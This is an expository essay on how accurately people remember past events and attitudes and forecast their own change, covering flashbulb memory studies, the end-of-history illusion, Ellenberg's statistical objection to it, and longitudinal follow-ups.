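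None of the students who had given a wrong account said that the original memory came back, even after reading about it in their own handwriting. Half of the 40 were extremely surprised by the differences, and another nine were moderately surprised. Harsch sorted their explanations into six kinds, and most students gave several:

| Explanation for the differences | Share of students |
|---|---|
| My current memory fits what I know about my life then | 90% |
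| It matches the picture in my mind | 82.5% |
| I forgot or left out unimportant details | 65% |
| Both things happened, at different moments | 62.5% |
| The first account must be right, but I don't remember it that way | 57.5% |
| I made a mistake in the first account | 15% |

The most common explanation resembles the reconstruction that Michael Ross described for attitudes. One student couldn't believe he had heard the news from his roommate, because the roommate had moved in with a girlfriend that semester and was hardly ever around. This was a sensible reason to expect a different source, but weak evidence against a note written the next day. Another student remembered hearing the news while driving home. In her first account, she was driving to school, on the same road in the opposite direction. After reading it, she still thought she had been going home.

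Most of the students whose memories had changed preferred the new version, and a few rejected the written one outright. Someone who finds an old diary entry that conflicts with her memory of her younger self might do the same. She can tell herself that she wrote it in a hurry or a bad mood, and she will sometimes be right, so the entry may not settle the question for her.

### September 11 and an ordinary event

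The Challenger study shows that flashbulb memories can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether they are worse or better than other memories, because the students didn't also describe an ordinary event. Talarico and Rubin added that comparison in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003). On September 12, 2001, they asked 54 students at Duke University how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks. They also asked each student about an everyday event from the days just before, such as a party or a sporting event.

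The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups of 18 and questioned them again after 7, 42 or 224 days. They counted how many details in each new account matched the first one. Over time, the number of consistent details fell and the number of inconsistent ones rose, at about the same rate for both memories.

The students' impressions of the two memories differed much more. They rated how vivid each memory was, how much they felt they were reliving it, and how strongly they believed it was accurate. These ratings fell for the everyday event but stayed high for September 11. Students who had reacted more strongly to the attacks at first, for example with a pounding heart, later believed more firmly in their memory of hearing the news, but their memories were not detectably more consistent.

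Each group was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in how quickly the two kinds of memory fade. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, found the same pattern over a full year, which makes a missed difference somewhat less likely. The students also had to choose everyday events memorable enough to describe, not a random sample of daily life, so the attacks may still have left better memories than a typical everyday event did.

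Many researchers now define flashbulb memories by how they feel rather than how accurate they are. Aizpurua Sanz, Migueles Seco and Unibaso-Markaida (2025) call them "vivid and confidently held" memories of how people learned about an important public event in *Flashbulb memories for the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state*.

### Ten years of September 11 memories

In a much larger study, *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (2009), Hirst, Buckner and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people from seven American cities one week, 11 months and 35 months after the attacks, though not everyone answered every time. The researchers asked people how they had learned of the attacks and what they remembered about the attacks themselves.

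Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) surveyed people again almost ten years after the attacks. *A Ten-year follow-up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* reports that people rapidly forgot both how they had heard the news and what had happened during the first year, after which forgetting leveled off, with no significant further change even at ten years. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people's confidence was still high at ten years. However, the review places most of the forgetting in the first three years, not the first one.

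People tended to repeat their mistakes about how they had heard the news, but they were more likely to correct mistakes about the attacks themselves. Someone who misremembers how many planes the hijackers took will probably hear the right number again on the news or from a friend, but if she wrongly remembers being at work when she heard about the attacks, nobody is likely to correct her.

In the 2009 survey, people recalled their emotional reactions less accurately than where they were or who had told them. Yet they remained convinced that they remembered their emotions accurately, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Not so total recall*. Their weaker recall of emotions seems to conflict with the fairly accurate memories of feelings about the 2016 election, but the comparison depends on how errors are scored. It is hard to say whether being two points off on a rating of fear is a bigger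 mistake than naming the wrong friend.

Some memories of important news have been more stable. In the 1990s Martin Conway and his colleagues reported that many people gave highly consistent accounts of how they had heard about Margaret Thatcher's resignation. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* (2023) describes two interviews, ten years apart, in which mothers recalled how they had learned that their child had a visual impairment. In the second interview, 53.3% gave the same account almost word for word, and nearly all the others kept its meaning.

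The mothers may have remembered the diagnosis so well because it concerned their own children and changed their lives. Most of the students in the Challenger study had only heard about something that happened to strangers. But the mothers' study can't detect anything they forgot or altered before the first interview, and most of the forgetting about September 11 happened early.

### Consistency and accuracy

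Talarico and Rubin treat consistency between a person's reports as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, because people can repeat the same mistake. The Challenger students did so. Of the 40 whom Harsch interviewed in 1989, 32 had exactly the same accuracy score as six months earlier. If the researchers had first questioned the students in 1988, they would have found mostly stable stories and might have concluded that the students' memories were excellent.

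Two reports can also differ without either being false. If a student first said that Mike was with him and later said "Mike and Sue," Talarico and Rubin counted one consistent detail and one inconsistent one, but he might have left Sue out the first time. Most of the inconsistent details were direct contradictions, though, so such omissions explain only part of the decline.

A more serious objection is that the first report may be wrong. Curci and Conway point out that researchers can rarely check how someone really learned of a public event, so they rely on substitutes, such as how many details the person gives, how confident the person is, and whether the account stays the same. One Challenger student raised a similar objection about his own first report, saying that he had rushed through the 1986 questionnaire.

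He may have been right, but this can't explain most of the errors. About a third of the students scored 0 or 1. If the errors were in their first reports, these students would have been wrong about nearly everything that had happened to them the day before, and then remembered it correctly two and a half years later. It is much more likely that the later memories were wrong.

Outside evidence can sometimes show that a memory is wrong even without an earlier report to compare it with. Neisser vividly remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio when news of the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted it. He held this memory for decades before he realized that nobody plays professional baseball in December. Other psychologists later suggested that he had been listening to a football game, since two football teams with the same names as New York baseball teams were playing that day. If so,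 he had remembered the occasion fairly well but got the sport wrong.

This objection applies less to studies of remembered attitudes. A pollster who asks a woman what answer she gave in 2003 can check her memory against his record, which is correct as long as he wrote her answer down properly. The Challenger students' first reports, however, described an event that nobody else had recorded, so researchers could not check them.

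### When confidence is informative

Confidence may be related to accuracy. Among the 40 students in the 1989 interviews, the correlation was 0.29. This wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.55. Confidence was more closely related to how well a student's last two accounts agreed, with a correlation of about 0.55, whether or not those accounts matched the first one. The students seem to have been confident partly because they had settled on one version of events.

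Eyewitness research gives better reasons to take confidence seriously. In a 2017 review, the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that witnesses who are highly confident when they first pick a suspect out of a police lineup are usually right, if the police run the lineup properly. A proper lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. The officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect, warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, and records the witness's confidence immediately after the identification.

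Confidence is much less informative by the time of a trial. A witness who hesitated at the lineup may have since learned that the police charged the man she picked, and may have seen his face many times. She can become certain without remembering the crime any better.

The Challenger students are more like the witness at the trial, because they were first asked how confident they were after two and a half years in which they could see the footage again and retell their stories. The 1986 questionnaire didn't ask about confidence, so the study can't show whether early confidence would have predicted which memories lasted. The eyewitness and flashbulb findings are therefore compatible, since they mostly concern confidence at different times. They also concern different tasks, namely picking out a face and describing a scene from memory.

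A person who wonders whether her values have changed over twenty years usually knows only how confident she is in her memory now. She could check how confident she was early on only if someone had written it down, and they would probably have written down her opinion too.

### From circumstances to opinions

Participants in these studies reported where they were and who told them the news, not what they thought about the space program or American foreign policy. RT could misremember hearing the news in her dorm room instead of a classroom without any of her opinions having changed. The "share of change noticed" therefore can't be calculated for her mistake, and the Challenger scores can't be used to estimate how badly people misremember their values.

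Memories of values could be better or worse than memories of circumstances. A person first hears a piece of news only once, but she may act on a value every week for years, which gives her many more chances to remember it. However, she could also substitute her current value for the old one. RT had no current version of where she heard about Challenger to substitute, so she may have drawn on another scene from the same day.

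The flashbulb studies apply more directly to the remembered scenes people cite as proof of what they used to think. Suppose the woman who now opposes the Iraq war says she can still see herself in her kitchen, shouting at the radio on the day of the invasion. The clarity of this memory and her confidence in it are weak evidence that she opposed the war in 2003.

She may really have shouted at the radio in that kitchen, but in 2006, after she had turned against the war. Misdating a memory by three years would usually hardly matter, but here it would hide that she had changed her mind, because she would be treating a real memory of her new opinion as evidence of her old one.

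## The original end-of-history studies and the statistical objection to them

In *The End of History Illusion*, published in *Science*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that adults of every age expect too little future change in themselves, for example in their values over the next ten years. They called this supposed error the end-of-history illusion and reported six studies of it with more than 19,000 people. Within days, a mathematician objected that most of these studies could have produced the same result even if everyone's forecasts had been perfect.

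### Forecasts from one group, memories from another

Quoidbach and colleagues asked some people to predict what they would be like in ten years and others to recall what they had been like ten years earlier, then compared the predictors with reporters ten years older. For example, 30-year-olds predicted what they would be like at 40, and 40-year-olds recalled what they had been like at 30, so both groups described the decade from 30 to 40. Comparing a person's past decade with their future one would be less fair, because people tend to change less as they get older and could be right to expect less change than they remember. The design also avoided having to wait and question the same people again, which Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) later did in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*.

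In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that measures five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again, either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they thought they would ten years later. For each trait, the researchers took the difference between the two ratings and ignored its sign, then averaged the five results. A woman who rates her extraversion at 5 and expects a 6 in ten years gets a change score of 1 for that trait, and so does a woman who expects a 4. The mathematician's objection depends on the sign being ignored.

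The second study comes closest to measuring value drift. Its 2,717 participants rated the importance of ten basic values from Schwartz's inventory, such as hedonism, success and security. In the third, 7,130 people named their favorite type of music, vacation and food, their favorite hobby and their best friend. They then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, or would be the same ten years later.

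In all three studies, predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older remembered. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much the change scores typically varied between people. The figures are rough conversions of the published regression coefficients.

| Topic | Gap between forecasts and memories | Gap among people 50 and older |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.28 | About the same |
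| Values | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Preferences | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The researchers recruited these participants through the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a French television show, and promised them feedback on their well-being but did not pay them. About 80% of the participants were women. Dotinga (2013), reporting the study for the news service HealthDay, called this a weakness, but it probably matters little, since the gap appeared among both men and women in all three studies. The choice of show may matter more, because people who watch a program about happiness and want feedback on their own well-being may be unusually keen on self-improvement, and so inclined to see their younger selves as very different.

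### Checking whether the memories were wrong

A gap between predicted and remembered change doesn't show which is wrong. The people recalling their past might have remembered more change than took place, while the people predicting their future were right to expect little.

Quoidbach and colleagues looked for an answer in a panel survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The Americans had answered a different questionnaire, with a different scale, so the researchers couldn't compare the changes point by point. Instead they used the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores from the same people agree. The version they chose is

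variance between people / (variance between people + variance from a shift that everyone shares + remaining variance)

It equals 1 if everyone gets the same score twice, and it falls as the two scores diverge. An ordinary correlation would stay at 1 if everyone's score rose by exactly one point, but this measure would fall. The results were:

- actual change, in the American panel: 0.52
- reported change, in the French sample: 0.51
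- predicted change, in the French sample: 0.65

A higher figure means less change. The researchers concluded that the reporters had been fairly accurate and that the predictors had expected too little change.

However, the intraclass correlation also depends on how much the people in a sample differ from one another. If the variance between people is 1 and individual changes add another 1, the correlation is 1/2, or 0.5. In a more varied group, where the variance between people is 2, the same changes give 2/3, or 0.67. The Americans were about seven years older than the French participants on average, only 55% of them were women, and they used a different scale. The close match between 0.52 and 0.51 could therefore be a coincidence.

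Noise is a bigger problem. The Americans answered twice, about ten years apart, so a bad mood on either day counted as change. The French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so a bad mood would have lowered both, and much of its effect would have cancelled out when one set was subtracted from the other.

Suppose that 13% of the variation in the American scores was noise of this kind. If the Americans had been in the same mood on both occasions, their figure would have been 0.52 + 0.13 = 0.65, the same as the predictors'. Bartels estimated about twice that much noise in ratings of presidential candidates, though personality ratings may be steadier.

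On this assumption the forecasts were about right and the reporters were wrong, because accurate memories would also have given 0.65 instead of 0.51. The reporters would have remembered too much change, like the students who took the study-skills course. The true amount of noise could be lower than 13%, and some noise, such as a careless tick, affects only one answer even in a single sitting. But a fairly ordinary amount of noise is enough to reverse the conclusion, so this check can't show which group was mistaken.

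### Ellenberg's objection

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected on his blog on January 5, 2013, the day after the article's publication date. He thought the researchers had made a subtle mistake. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a psychological statistics blog, quotes him calling it "one which kills a big chunk of the paper". In a comment on Centives' *The End Of History And You*, a reader linked to his argument and summarized it as "Predicting your preferences is different from predicting the changes in your preferences."

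Suppose a trait is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over ten years. A man who now scores 5 knows he will end up at 4 or 6. If a researcher asks what he will score in ten years, his best answer is 5, the average of the two. His squared error will then be 1 either way. If he says 4 or 6, he will be right half the time and off by two points the other half, for an average squared error of 2. The researcher compares his forecast with his current score, also 5, and records a predicted change of zero.

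Ten years later, everyone like him has changed by one point and can truthfully report it. The forecasts and the memories are both as good as they could be, yet comparing them seems to show that people expect no change and then change by a point.

In symbols, let c be a person's current score and p the score they will have in ten years (not the P of earlier sections, which was a recorded past answer). E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Then:

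- someone who gives the best forecast gets a change score of |E(p) − c|
- reporters who remember accurately have an average change score of E|p − c|

The first can never be larger than the second. In a forecast, possible rises and falls cancel out before the researcher ignores the sign. In the reports, each person has already risen or fallen, so the researcher ignores the sign first and nothing cancels. The two are equal only if the trait can't move in both directions, as the last row of this table shows:

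| Chance of rising by 1 (otherwise it falls by 1) | Change in the best forecast | Average change that occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Averaging across five traits or ten values doesn't help if the researchers have already ignored the sign of each difference.

The objection applies fully to the study of values, and might explain why the gap was largest there. Many people have some idea of how their personality will develop, such as becoming calmer or better organized. It is harder to guess whether success will matter more or less to you in ten years. The less people know about the direction of a change, the larger the gap would be, even among perfect forecasters. This explanation is a guess, and people may also be worse at forecasting their values.

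Ellenberg's argument shows that this comparison can't establish that people forecast badly, but it leaves open whether they do. A fairer comparison would keep the sign of each change. If 40-year-olds say they have become, on average, 0.2 points more agreeable since they were 30, then 30-year-olds should expect to gain about 0.2 points. Even this comparison would miss people who judge the average trend correctly but underestimate how far they might stray from it.

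Commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the researchers' public raw data. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that they found the effect largely disappeared when analyzed correctly, which was possible for only some of the data. Informal work in blog comments deserves less weight than a published reanalysis. The post concludes that the illusion, if it exists, is probably much smaller and more fragile than it first seemed.

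Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about the size of a change instead of the final score, as Lowenthal and Loewenstein had done with the Pennsylvania voters.

### The question about changing "as a person"

Quoidbach and colleagues had seen part of the difficulty. Predictors might expect to change without knowing how, and so might not feel confident predicting anything specific. The researchers therefore asked another 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person over the last 10 years" or how much they would change over the next 10.

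This question doesn't ask about the direction of change, so rises and falls needn't cancel out. The man who will end up at 4 or 6 can say he expects to change. People looking ahead still expected less change than people ten years older remembered. David Berreby, who summarized Ellenberg's objection for Big Think, considered this the only study in the article that compared like with like.

The general question is the article's best answer to Ellenberg, but Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thinks that even this question doesn't entirely deal with the problem of direction. One possible reason is that a woman answering it may picture herself in ten years and compare that picture with herself today. If the picture is her single best guess, it already averages out the possible rises and falls.

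Answers to the general question are also more vulnerable to memory errors than answers to the questions about traits. Researchers could at least use the American panel to estimate roughly how much personality scores change. There is no such estimate of how much people change "as a person", and it is hard to say what one would look like. Someone who has had two children and moved to another country since she was 30 can easily name things that changed her, and may exaggerate their effect. People's memories and forecasts disagree on average, but their answers can't show which are more accurate.

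In another follow-up, 613 people gave both a report and a forecast on the personality questionnaire. The gap remained, so it probably wasn't caused by the two groups understanding words like "agreeable" differently. But the researchers still ignored whether each change was positive or negative, so this study doesn't address Ellenberg's objection.

### Same or different

The questions about preferences seem safer, because a favorite hobby can't rise or fall. But a yes-or-no question can create the same problem.

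Suppose a woman thinks that each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing over the next ten years. "Same" is the better answer for each one, since it has a 60% chance of being right. She therefore answers "same" five times and is scored as predicting no change. Yet she expects two of the five to change on average, and if the changes are independent, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one will. She can therefore be right to expect her tastes to change even though "same" is her best answer to every question.

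The yes-or-no format can also make people predict too much change. If each preference had a 60% chance of changing, she should say "different" for all five, although only three would change on average. The format makes people look too confident in their stability only when they think each change is possible but unlikely, which is probably how many people think about losing their best friend.

The participants could express some of this uncertainty. According to the article's supplement, they answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the researchers reduced the answers to two categories "for the sake of clarity". The coefficient for the gap between forecasts and memories was 0.06 on the original scale (about 0.12 standard deviations) and 0.19 after the reduction (about 0.38 standard deviations).

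Ellenberg's argument leads us to expect a difference of this kind. Suppose the woman with a 40% chance of changing each preference ticks 2 for every one. Ten years later, people like her remember what happened, so they tick 1 for the 60% of preferences that stayed the same and 4 for the 40% that changed, for an average of 2.2. The gap between 2 and 2.2 is small on a scale from 1 to 4, but once the researchers convert every 2 to "same" and every 4 to "different", it becomes a gap between no changes and two changes out of five.

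The effect on the four-point scale was still statistically significant, so some underestimation may remain. But with more than 7,000 people, even a very small gap would be significant, and as the example shows, a small gap can also appear when nobody has made a mistake.

Quoidbach and colleagues chose to study preferences partly because they thought people would remember them well. They argued that people who had kept the same best friend for ten years were unlikely to misremember having had a different one. That seems right for best friends but less convincing for a favorite type of food. Jarrett points out that the researchers cited no data on how accurately people remember their old preferences.

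Errors of memory could make the real gap larger or smaller than the measured one. If the reporters remembered their old tastes as more like their present ones than they were, they reported too few changes, and the forecasts were further off than they appear. The forecasts were better than they appear if the reporters remembered too much change. The same uncertainty applies to the study of values.

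### A concert in ten years

In the last study, 170 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk said how much they would pay for a concert. Some named their current favorite band and the most they would pay today to see it in ten years. The others named the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80. The researchers concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now.

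Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply here, because the researchers compared average prices without discarding the signs of any differences. If a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she will still value the concert at $150 and a 40% chance that she won't care about it at all, she should pay up to $90. People like her will later value it at $90 on average, so good forecasts and accurate reports should have the same average. She would overpay only if she named the most likely figure, $150, and ignored the chance that her taste will change.

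But the two groups were pricing different things. Jarrett notes that people know a great deal about what has happened to an old favorite, and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times. People thinking about a current favorite could hope that its best work was still to come. Both would be reasons to pay more for the current favorite that have little to do with expecting one's taste to stay the same. The prices were also hypothetical, and people often name sums they would hesitate to pay.

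### Two proposed causes

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might expect too little change, while acknowledging that their data can't show what causes the illusion.

The first is that most people think their personality is attractive, their values admirable and their preferences wise, so they may not like to think of losing them. They also like to believe they know themselves well, and the prospect of becoming someone different threatens that belief.

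The second is that change is hard to imagine. Inventing a future self is usually harder than reconstructing a past one, and people may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. The students who struggled to list 12 childhood events seem to have made a similar inference.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people underestimate change because they are satisfied with themselves, those who dislike themselves should expect more change, and people should foresee change more easily in an acquaintance than in themselves. If they underestimate it because change is hard to imagine, they should underestimate change in acquaintances too, and helping them picture specific changes should lead them to predict more change. Jarrett doubts the satisfaction explanation because many people are full of self-doubt, and he asks whether people would also underestimate change in others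 or in human culture.

The article reports no tests of these predictions. The participants had also filled in questionnaires on depression and life satisfaction for other projects, so a rough test of the first prediction might have been possible, but the result would have been hard to interpret. An unhappy man may hope to become calmer and more outgoing, and because his forecast has a definite direction, he gets a large change score. A contented man who thinks he could change just as much, but doesn't know in which direction, gets a score near zero.

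## Following people over time to test their forecasts of change

The surest way to check a forecast of change is to follow the person who made it. A researcher asks people how they rate something now and how they expect to rate it later, records both answers, and asks the first question again when that time comes. The 2013 studies mostly compared some people's forecasts with other people's memories, so errors in either could have caused the gap. Comparing people's forecasts with their own later ratings does not rely on memory.

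Let F be the forecast she gives at the same time as her earlier answer P. Her predicted change is F − P, which the researcher can later compare with her actual change, C − P.

Following people over time leaves at least two problems. If researchers ignore the signs of the changes, Ellenberg's objection still applies, and a perfect forecaster who can't tell whether his score will rise or fall will seem to expect too little change. Noise also makes people seem to expect too little change, because it adds more to C − P than to F − P, whose ratings come from a single sitting. Researchers can reduce the first problem by keeping the signs or by asking people for the odds that they will change.

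### Voters who gave odds

In August 1996, Lowenthal and Loewenstein asked their Pennsylvania voters to rate five topics from 0 to 100 and to estimate the percent chance that a rating would move by at least 10 points in either direction within two months. Interviewers first reminded them that people sometimes change their opinions, so that acknowledging the possibility wouldn't seem like admitting doubt. In October, 163 of the voters rated the topics again.

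| Topic | Gave a chance of 50% or more | Moved by 10 points or more | Moved, among those who gave less than 50% | Moved, among those who gave 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 29% | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Importance of the environment | 18% | 47% | 40% | 68% |
| Bill Clinton | 28% | 53% | 47% | 65% |
| Bob Dole | 32% | 48% | 44% | 56% |
| Most important national problem | 25% | 52% | 47% | 69% |

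The researchers counted anyone who gave a chance of 50% or more as predicting a change, and compared the first two columns. That comparison is unfair to the voters, because if everyone had said 45%, and 45% had then changed, the forecasts would have been perfect, but the table would show that nobody had predicted a change.

The fourth column is a better test. Voters who gave their rating a less than even chance of changing went on to change it between 40% and 54% of the time. Their forecasts could have been right only if nearly all of them had meant a chance of about 45%, and on welfare reform even that would have been too low. So these voters probably expected their ratings to be steadier than they were.

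It is less certain whether voters misjudged their opinions, because some of the change in their answers was noise. To forecast that noise, they would have needed to know how inconsistently they use the scale. Even when voters correctly expected a change, they could rarely forecast its direction.

Voters with extreme ratings changed them the least, but they also most underestimated their chance of changing. Lowenthal and Loewenstein suggest that a drop from 95 to 85 may not feel like a change to the voter. They also worry that voters who don't know how temporary their feelings are could pass drastic laws by referendum and soon regret them. Their data give this worry limited support, since only 3% to 12% of voters, depending on the topic, crossed the midpoint of the scale. But the fall of 1996 was quiet for an election year, and opinions might change more in a crisis.

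Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, argue that people's mistaken belief in the stability of their own attitudes is linked to political polarization. The overconfidence of the most extreme Pennsylvania voters fits this idea. But those voters also changed the least, so even with a more accurate view of themselves, they would have expected to probably keep their positions.

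### Students who expected to improve

Molouki and colleagues collected forecasts, later ratings and recollections from the same people. Their first study followed 155 American college students from December 2013 to December 2014. The second followed 203 graduating seniors over a shorter period, from May to September 2016, but all of them left college in that time.

The students rated themselves on the five personality traits used in the 2013 studies and on the importance of ten values, including security, achievement and tradition. The seniors also filled in a longer personality questionnaire and answered ten factual questions, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States.

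When the researchers counted only the size of changes and not their direction, students underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. Forecasts fell short of actual change by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, and recollections by 0.51. Students also predicted less change than they later remembered, as in the 2013 studies, but this gap was only 0.18.

When the direction of change was counted as well as its size, the forecasts had a different fault. Students in the first study expected their personality ratings to rise by an average of nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale over the year, but the ratings rose by about 0.3. The 78 students whose overall ratings fell had predicted a gain of 3.6 points, on average, and lost 12.3. The 77 whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 and gained 13.1.

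The improvers and the decliners had both predicted a gain on average, so the decliners made larger errors on every measure. The last column of the table shows how much larger their errors were.

| Measure | Interval | Did students underestimate the size of changes? | Extra error among decliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, 5 questions (0 to 100) | 12 months | Yes | 10.5 points |
| Values (9-point scale) | 12 months | Yes | 0.6 points |
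| Personality, 5 questions (0 to 100) | 4 months | Yes | 6.0 points |
| Personality, 10 questions (7-point scale) | 4 months | The exception | 0.7 points |
| Values (9-point scale) | 4 months | Yes | 0.3 points |
| Quiz (10 questions) | 4 months | Yes | 0.6 questions |

Differences in measurement noise may explain the exception in the third column. When another group of people answered the two personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at about 0.80 on the short version and 0.92 on the long one. If nobody's personality changed in those two weeks and the errors follow a bell curve, a person's two scores would still differ by an average of about half a standard deviation on the short version and 0.3 on the long one. The students seemed to underestimate change on the noisier questionnaire but not on the more reliable one. We would expect this if noise caused much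 of the overall pattern, though a single exception doesn't prove that it did.

The quiz has the same weakness, although its scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of themselves. If a student has an even chance of answering each question correctly, her scores on two sets of ten questions will differ by nearly two points on average, even if she has learned and forgotten nothing.

Optimism is the more reliable finding, because random ups and downs cancel out when researchers average signed changes over many people. It also complicates the end-of-history illusion, because on average these students expected to keep improving rather than stay the same. Fewer of them predicted a decline than experienced one.

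The results on values bear most directly on value drift, but they are harder to interpret. Molouki and colleagues left out conformity and treated a rise in any of the other nine values as an improvement, because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased to see those nine increase. If a student comes to rate security two points higher and self-direction two points lower, her average stays the same and she counts as unchanged, even though she may now choose differently when the two conflict. Measuring the size of each change regardless of direction would reveal hers, but would also count noise as change. A better test would record the direction of change for each value separately and compare it with the direction students predicted.

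### One panel, two verdicts

Midlife in the United States, or MIDUS, has surveyed American adults three times, about nine years apart. Each time, participants rated their life overall at present, ten years earlier and, as they expected it to be, ten years later, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Two teams used these ratings to test the end-of-history illusion and came to opposite conclusions.

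Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, analyzed the 2,390 people who had given all the required ratings. At the second survey, these people rated their lives at 7.98 on average and expected 8.20 in ten years. Nine years later, their average rating was 7.94, so the improvement they expected had not occurred. Adults under 60 were generally too optimistic, while older adults expected too steep a decline.

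The researchers also compared the size of each person's predicted and actual change, ignoring its direction. They found that 37.7% had predicted the right amount, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little. They concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change.

That way of counting is generous. By the same method, 74% were either accurate or expected too little change. Among those who got the amount wrong, more expected too little change than too much. The "accurate" group also includes anyone who expected to rise by a point and instead fell by a point. Only 31.6% correctly predicted the rating they would give, so about 6% of the sample predicted the right amount of change in the wrong direction.

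Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average satisfaction can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. They compared this to the elevators in a skyscraper, whose average height barely varies although each one keeps moving. A small example shows how the two approaches can disagree:

| | Now | Forecast | Ten years later | Predicted change | Actual change |
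|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 6 | 8 | +1 | +3 |
| Ben | 8 | 9 | 5 | +1 | −3 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | +1 | 0 |

On average, Ann and Ben predicted a gain of 1 and gained nothing, so by that measure they expected too much change. But each of them predicted a change of 1 and changed by 3, so individually they expected too little. Neither comparison shows that Ben, whose life got much worse, had expected it to get slightly better.

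Quoidbach and colleagues compared the sizes of predicted and actual changes in satisfaction among 3,909 MIDUS participants, ignoring whether the changes were up or down. Participants' satisfaction changed by about 0.15 points more than they had predicted. The gap appeared among people from their early 40s to their early 70s. People over 75 seemed to predict too much change, although there were few of them.

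The two teams barely disagree about the numbers. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reports a similar analysis by the original researchers on their own sample, in which people changed by an average of 0.97 points, regardless of direction, against a predicted 0.82. When the researchers took direction into account, which they said matters very much, they found that people had expected 0.26 points too much improvement.

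The problem Ellenberg raised and the noise in a single rating out of 10 could each make good forecasts of change look too small, so a gap of 0.15 points is weak evidence that people underestimated how much they would change.

The averages, spreads and correlations that Harris and Busseri published allow a more direct test. People's forecasts missed their later ratings by about 1.8 points, measured as the square root of the average squared error. If everyone had predicted no change in their satisfaction, they would have missed by about 1.5 points. People's current ratings also correlated more strongly with their later ratings (0.52) than their forecasts did (0.36).

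So people would have forecast better by predicting less change, not more. Their lives did change, but often not in the ways they had expected.

### Japan and the United States

*Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared 3,987 Americans from the second MIDUS survey with 1,027 people from a matching survey in Japan. In both countries, people remembered more change in their life satisfaction over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. The gap was 0.34 points for Americans and 0.16 for the Japanese. Americans also had a larger gap for family relationships (0.78 and 0.32) and work (0.62 and 0.25), but the two countries did not differ detectably for money or health.

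In a second study, 815 Americans and 794 Japanese recruited online described their personalities now, ten years ago and ten years ahead. The gap was again larger among the Americans (0.16 points on a seven-point scale) than among the Japanese (0.05 points).

These studies measured how much more change people remember than expect. Participants gave all three answers at one sitting, and nobody followed up to see how they turned out, so the results don't show that Americans are worse forecasters. The difference might come from memory. The Americans tended to describe the past as worse than the present, while the Japanese, on average across the five areas of life, described it as better. Harris and Busseri compared Americans' memories with their earlier ratings and found that they remembered gaining about half a point of satisfaction over the previous decade, when their ratings had risen by only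 0.07.

A small gap between remembered and expected change needn't mean good judgment either. *Personality change across the life span* followed people in Japan and the United States and found that personality ratings fluctuated more over time among the Japanese. If that reflects real change and not less consistent answers, Japanese participants who remembered and expected similar, modest change could have been wrong about both.

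Haas and Omura suggest that self-esteem explains part of the cultural difference, because people who think well of themselves may like to see the past as something they have overcome. In their analysis, self-esteem accounted for part of the difference in life satisfaction, but not for the difference in family relationships or work, where the countries differed most.

### What people believe about everyone else

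People might expect too little change in themselves because they think adults in general don't change much. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) examined this belief in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average in the population, between ages 15 and 90. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all") to 11 ("a lot"). The five personality traits averaged 5.4 and were among the seven characteristics that participants considered most stable.

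The researchers then estimated the actual averages from eight long-running panels in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with a total of 166,971 participants. Nobody was followed from 15 to 90, so the team combined data from people of different ages and adjusted for when they were born and surveyed. Over that age range, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rose by 0.48. Life satisfaction fell by 0.51 and self-esteem rose by 0.22, although the public had rated both as more changeable than any of the five traits.

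People knew something about change in general. Silicon Canals reports that their ratings correlated with the estimated changes at 0.59 when the researchers compared the two ends of life, and at 0.55 when they added up all the changes in between. The exception was personality, where the public placed all five traits too low on both measures in the main analysis.

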